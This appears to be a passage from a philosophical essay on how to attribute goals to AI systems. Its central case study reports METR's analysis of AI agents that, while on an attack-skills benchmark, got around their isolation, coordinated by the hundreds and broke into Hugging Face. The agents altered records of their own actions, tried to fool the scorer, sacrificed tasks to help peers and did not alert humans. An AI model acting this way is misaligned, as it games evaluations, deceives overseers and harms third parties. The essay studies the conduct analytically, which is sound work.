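To tell whether an internal state is a belief, a goal or a representation of what the user wants, researchers have to change it and observe the effects. Suppose a probe finds what looks like a goal of keeping the soil wet in the assistant that runs the nursery's greenhouse. The experimenters change the internal state so that the probe reads "dry soil" instead. If the state was a belief about the soil, the assistant should now report that the soil is dry and open the taps. If it was the assistant's goal, the assistant should still report the moisture correctly but close the taps, cancel an order for a new hose, and look for another way to dry the soil if the drains are blocked. If it represented what the user wants, the assistant's account of the user's wishes should change as well, and telling the assistant that a different person is now in charge should weaken the effect.

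If experimenters change an internal state that they think represents a system's goal of watering plants, the new behaviour must also appear in situations they didn't use to find that state. Otherwise, the state may only control the taps directly. The experimenters should also make random changes of the same size for comparison, because damaging a network can stop it watering plants even if the damage doesn't affect a represented goal. Positive results on all these tests would be strong evidence that a represented goal was causing the actions, and would support the view that having a goal involves internal states, not only patterns in behaviour.

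Negative results would be less decisive, because a search for a stored goal might find nothing in an animal or network that reliably reaches its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard describe research by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that mice encode their progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard interpret this as showing that the mice can reach a goal without representing it explicitly.

### The attack on Hugging Face

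In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People disagreed about what the agents were trying to do, so the incident is a good test of goal attribution outside a toy environment.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures skill at attacking software. Each task requires the agent to use one particular flaw to obtain a piece of data, called a flag, that proves it succeeded. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw, so many agents had impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes what followed. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and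 examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 later took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

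OpenAI at first described the models as breaking in to obtain test solutions. Fortune (2026) gave the same account in July, adding that the models had correctly worked out where the solutions were. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the software that would grade them so that they could fool it. The agents may instead have been trying to help one another, or repeating a habit of joining in that they had picked up during training.

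| Description of the agents | What it predicts | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| They wanted the answers | An agent that can already produce its flag has little reason to attack | Agents had a general way to produce flags before the attack, and attacked anyway |
| They wanted to fool the scorer | Agents pursue whatever might reveal or influence the grading | Several otherwise unrelated projects had this purpose |
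| They wanted to help one another | Agents accept risks that bring them no benefit | Some ruined their own tasks to gain information for the rest |
| They had a habit of joining in | Agents take part without asking whether it helps | Many took on roles with little deliberation |

The best evidence for METR's description is the agents' mistaken belief that the scorer would check their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They got this belief from reading the paper that introduced the benchmark, but OpenAI's version made no such check. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting that flag.

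Many of the agents spent days trying to make their success look legitimate. They tried to alter the records of their own actions, to swap their targets for easier ones, and to find out what the scorer did after an agent had finished. Anyone who predicted their behaviour from how the scoring really worked would have expected them to submit and stop. Crediting them with both a goal and a false belief predicts what they did instead. The commands they used in these attempts had little in common, but one aim and one mistaken belief connect them, much as "wants the food" connects the mouse's fifth step with its detour.

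The case also comes close to meeting Ward and colleagues' test for intended outcomes. These agents effectively had the flag and still attacked, so getting the flag doesn't fully explain the attack. But "answers" could mean worked solutions, which an agent might study or copy. METR reports that many agents were already confident their tasks had no proper solution, so they would have had little use for one.

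METR's figures on motives are less clear than its headline. An AI system read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and listed every motive it detected.

| Motive detected | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
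| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the system had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. METR says the two were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want records of earlier attempts because they reveal how the scorer works. METR also says it didn't have time to check the classifications in detail, and it found that its AI analysts made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The conclusion that the scorer mattered more than the answers is well supported for the group as a whole, but a particular agent could easily be misclassified.

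The other two descriptions explain behavior that the scorer doesn't. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to wreck their own tasks, and sent the results to the others. An agent aiming to pass its own test would be expected to avoid such experiments, though many of these agents thought they had already disqualified themselves and so were risking little. Another agent set up an experiment, then removed it after judging that the risk to its own task was too high. The aim of helping others seems to have had a real influence, but agents often didn't act on it when doing so put their own tasks at risk.

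Some independent evidence supports the habit description. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents' training had included cooperating with other agents in certain cases. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, reported OpenAI's finding that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Of the 533 agents that had been communicating for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined, many without a clear idea of how it would help. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task but said it joined because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

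These descriptions are compatible, and the simplest account probably combines them: the agents were trained to pass tests and to cooperate, and they shared a false belief about the test. The incident also complicates the picture of AI failure as an industrial accident, because hundreds of agents pursued the same unwanted aim for days. Hägele and colleagues had warned that bias could dominate where the objective is badly specified, as it is in an impossible task where only success counts. They also argue that variance accumulates unless something corrects it. The agents checked one another's results, exposed bad predictions and passed on their notes, which may have kept the group pursuing the same aim when single agents would have drifted.

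Some agents even showed something like intention in Bratman's sense. One promised to run an experiment that would probably end its chances. It later tried to postpone the experiment by two hours, and another agent urged it to keep its promise. The first agent decided to keep it, and METR thinks it probably did. The promise worked much like the gardener's plan to water on Wednesday. But the promise was in the text the agent was reading, so a defender of the character view could say the model was continuing the story of an agent that keeps its word. As with the greenhouse assistant, the two descriptions predict the same actions.

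### When an attribution supports a forecast

The descriptions predict different behavior under changed conditions. Suppose OpenAI had truthfully told the agents that the scorer looked only at the flag. Agents that wanted to pass by fooling the scorer should then have submitted their flags and left Hugging Face alone, whereas many agents that were joining in out of habit would have attacked anyway. An agent with no others to talk to should lose the motive to help them and much of the habit of joining in, but keep its interest in the scorer.

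Nobody has reported these experiments. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, though The Decoder reported that METR wants such investigations to cover this question. OpenAI has deactivated the research model, and METR could not query it. The attribution therefore explains the July attack well but supports forecasts mainly for similar conditions: impossible tasks, a grader the agents distrust, and a channel to other agents.

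What developers should do depends on why the agents acted as they did. If the agents wanted answers, protecting the answers better would remove the temptation. If they wanted to fool the scorer, developers would do better to remove impossible tasks and let agents report that a task can't be done. If they had a habit of cooperating, training would need to change, because the habit would carry over to tasks that have no scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. That is true in each of these cases, so it doesn't help developers choose between the remedies.

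The distinction between bias and variance also affects how much repeated attempts help. If a system fails at random one time in ten, three independent attempts will all fail only once in a thousand, but if it fails because certain conditions bring out a wrong aim, all three may fail together as often as one time in ten. Hägele and colleagues showed that repetition reduces random error in o4-mini: averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. The July incident was closer to the case of a wrong aim. METR searched all its records and found at most six agents that considered alerting a human. None of them sent an alert, so a developer could not have relied on some copies of the model to report the rest.

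A goal attribution is most reliable when it has already held up under the kind of change in question. Everitt and colleagues' ranking of models held across different block-stacking tasks, so it is a reasonable guide to how the models would rank on another one. Applying the ranking to a task involving a greenhouse would be a guess, and applying it to an attack on a company would be a less reliable guess.

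### Goals and interests

Some philosophers think that if AI systems have goals, it may matter morally whether they achieve them. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon matter morally for their own sake. They give one argument from consciousness and another from agency. The second is that sufficiently robust agency may be enough for moral status, and that AI systems with such agency may exist in the near future. They don't claim to know that either premise is true, but they think the probability that some AI systems will soon matter morally is too high to ignore, so companies should start to assess their systems and prepare policies.

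Robust agency requires much more than a goal in the least demanding sense: the agent must pursue goals through states that work like beliefs, desires and intentions. In more demanding forms, the agent can also reflect on those states and endorse or reject them, or judge what it has reason to do. The agents in the July incident planned, made commitments and sometimes questioned whether the attack was ethical. This behaviour is relevant to the argument, although the questioning rarely changed what they did.

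Having a goal is different from having an interest. Something has an interest if events can go well or badly *for* it. A heater controller has the goal of keeping a room near 20 degrees, but opening a window doesn't harm it. The gardener is worse off when her seedlings die, not only because she failed to grow them, but also because she cared about them, is disappointed, and has had her summer plans spoiled.

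Some philosophers think a being with desires can have well-being even if it has no feelings. On desire theories of well-being, a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that several leading theories of mind and of well-being together imply that some existing AI agents have well-being, perhaps even without consciousness. They present this as a reason for caution and don't claim to have proved it.

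Others reply that nothing can be good or bad for a system that feels nothing. On that view, evidence about goals is only indirectly relevant to moral status, for instance if the mechanisms that produce complex planning also tend to produce experience. Even someone who accepts a desire theory has to explain which goals count as desires, or the theory will give moral status to the heater too. Block-stacking scores and consistent answers to questions can't show whether a model's goals are desires, since the results would be the same whether or not anything mattered to the model.

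It is also unclear whose interests they would be. On the character view, the possible holders include the network, the Assistant it portrays, and a single run of the Assistant on one task. Their interests would differ, since ending a run might end one agent without affecting the others. During the July incident, an agent with plenty of time left on its task agreed to give up its run for an experiment that might help the other agents, reasoning that its own "utility" was perhaps already near zero. In context, this most likely meant that it expected to fail its test anyway. Its reasoning helps predict that it would accept the end of its run, but does not establish whether ending the run was bad for anyone.
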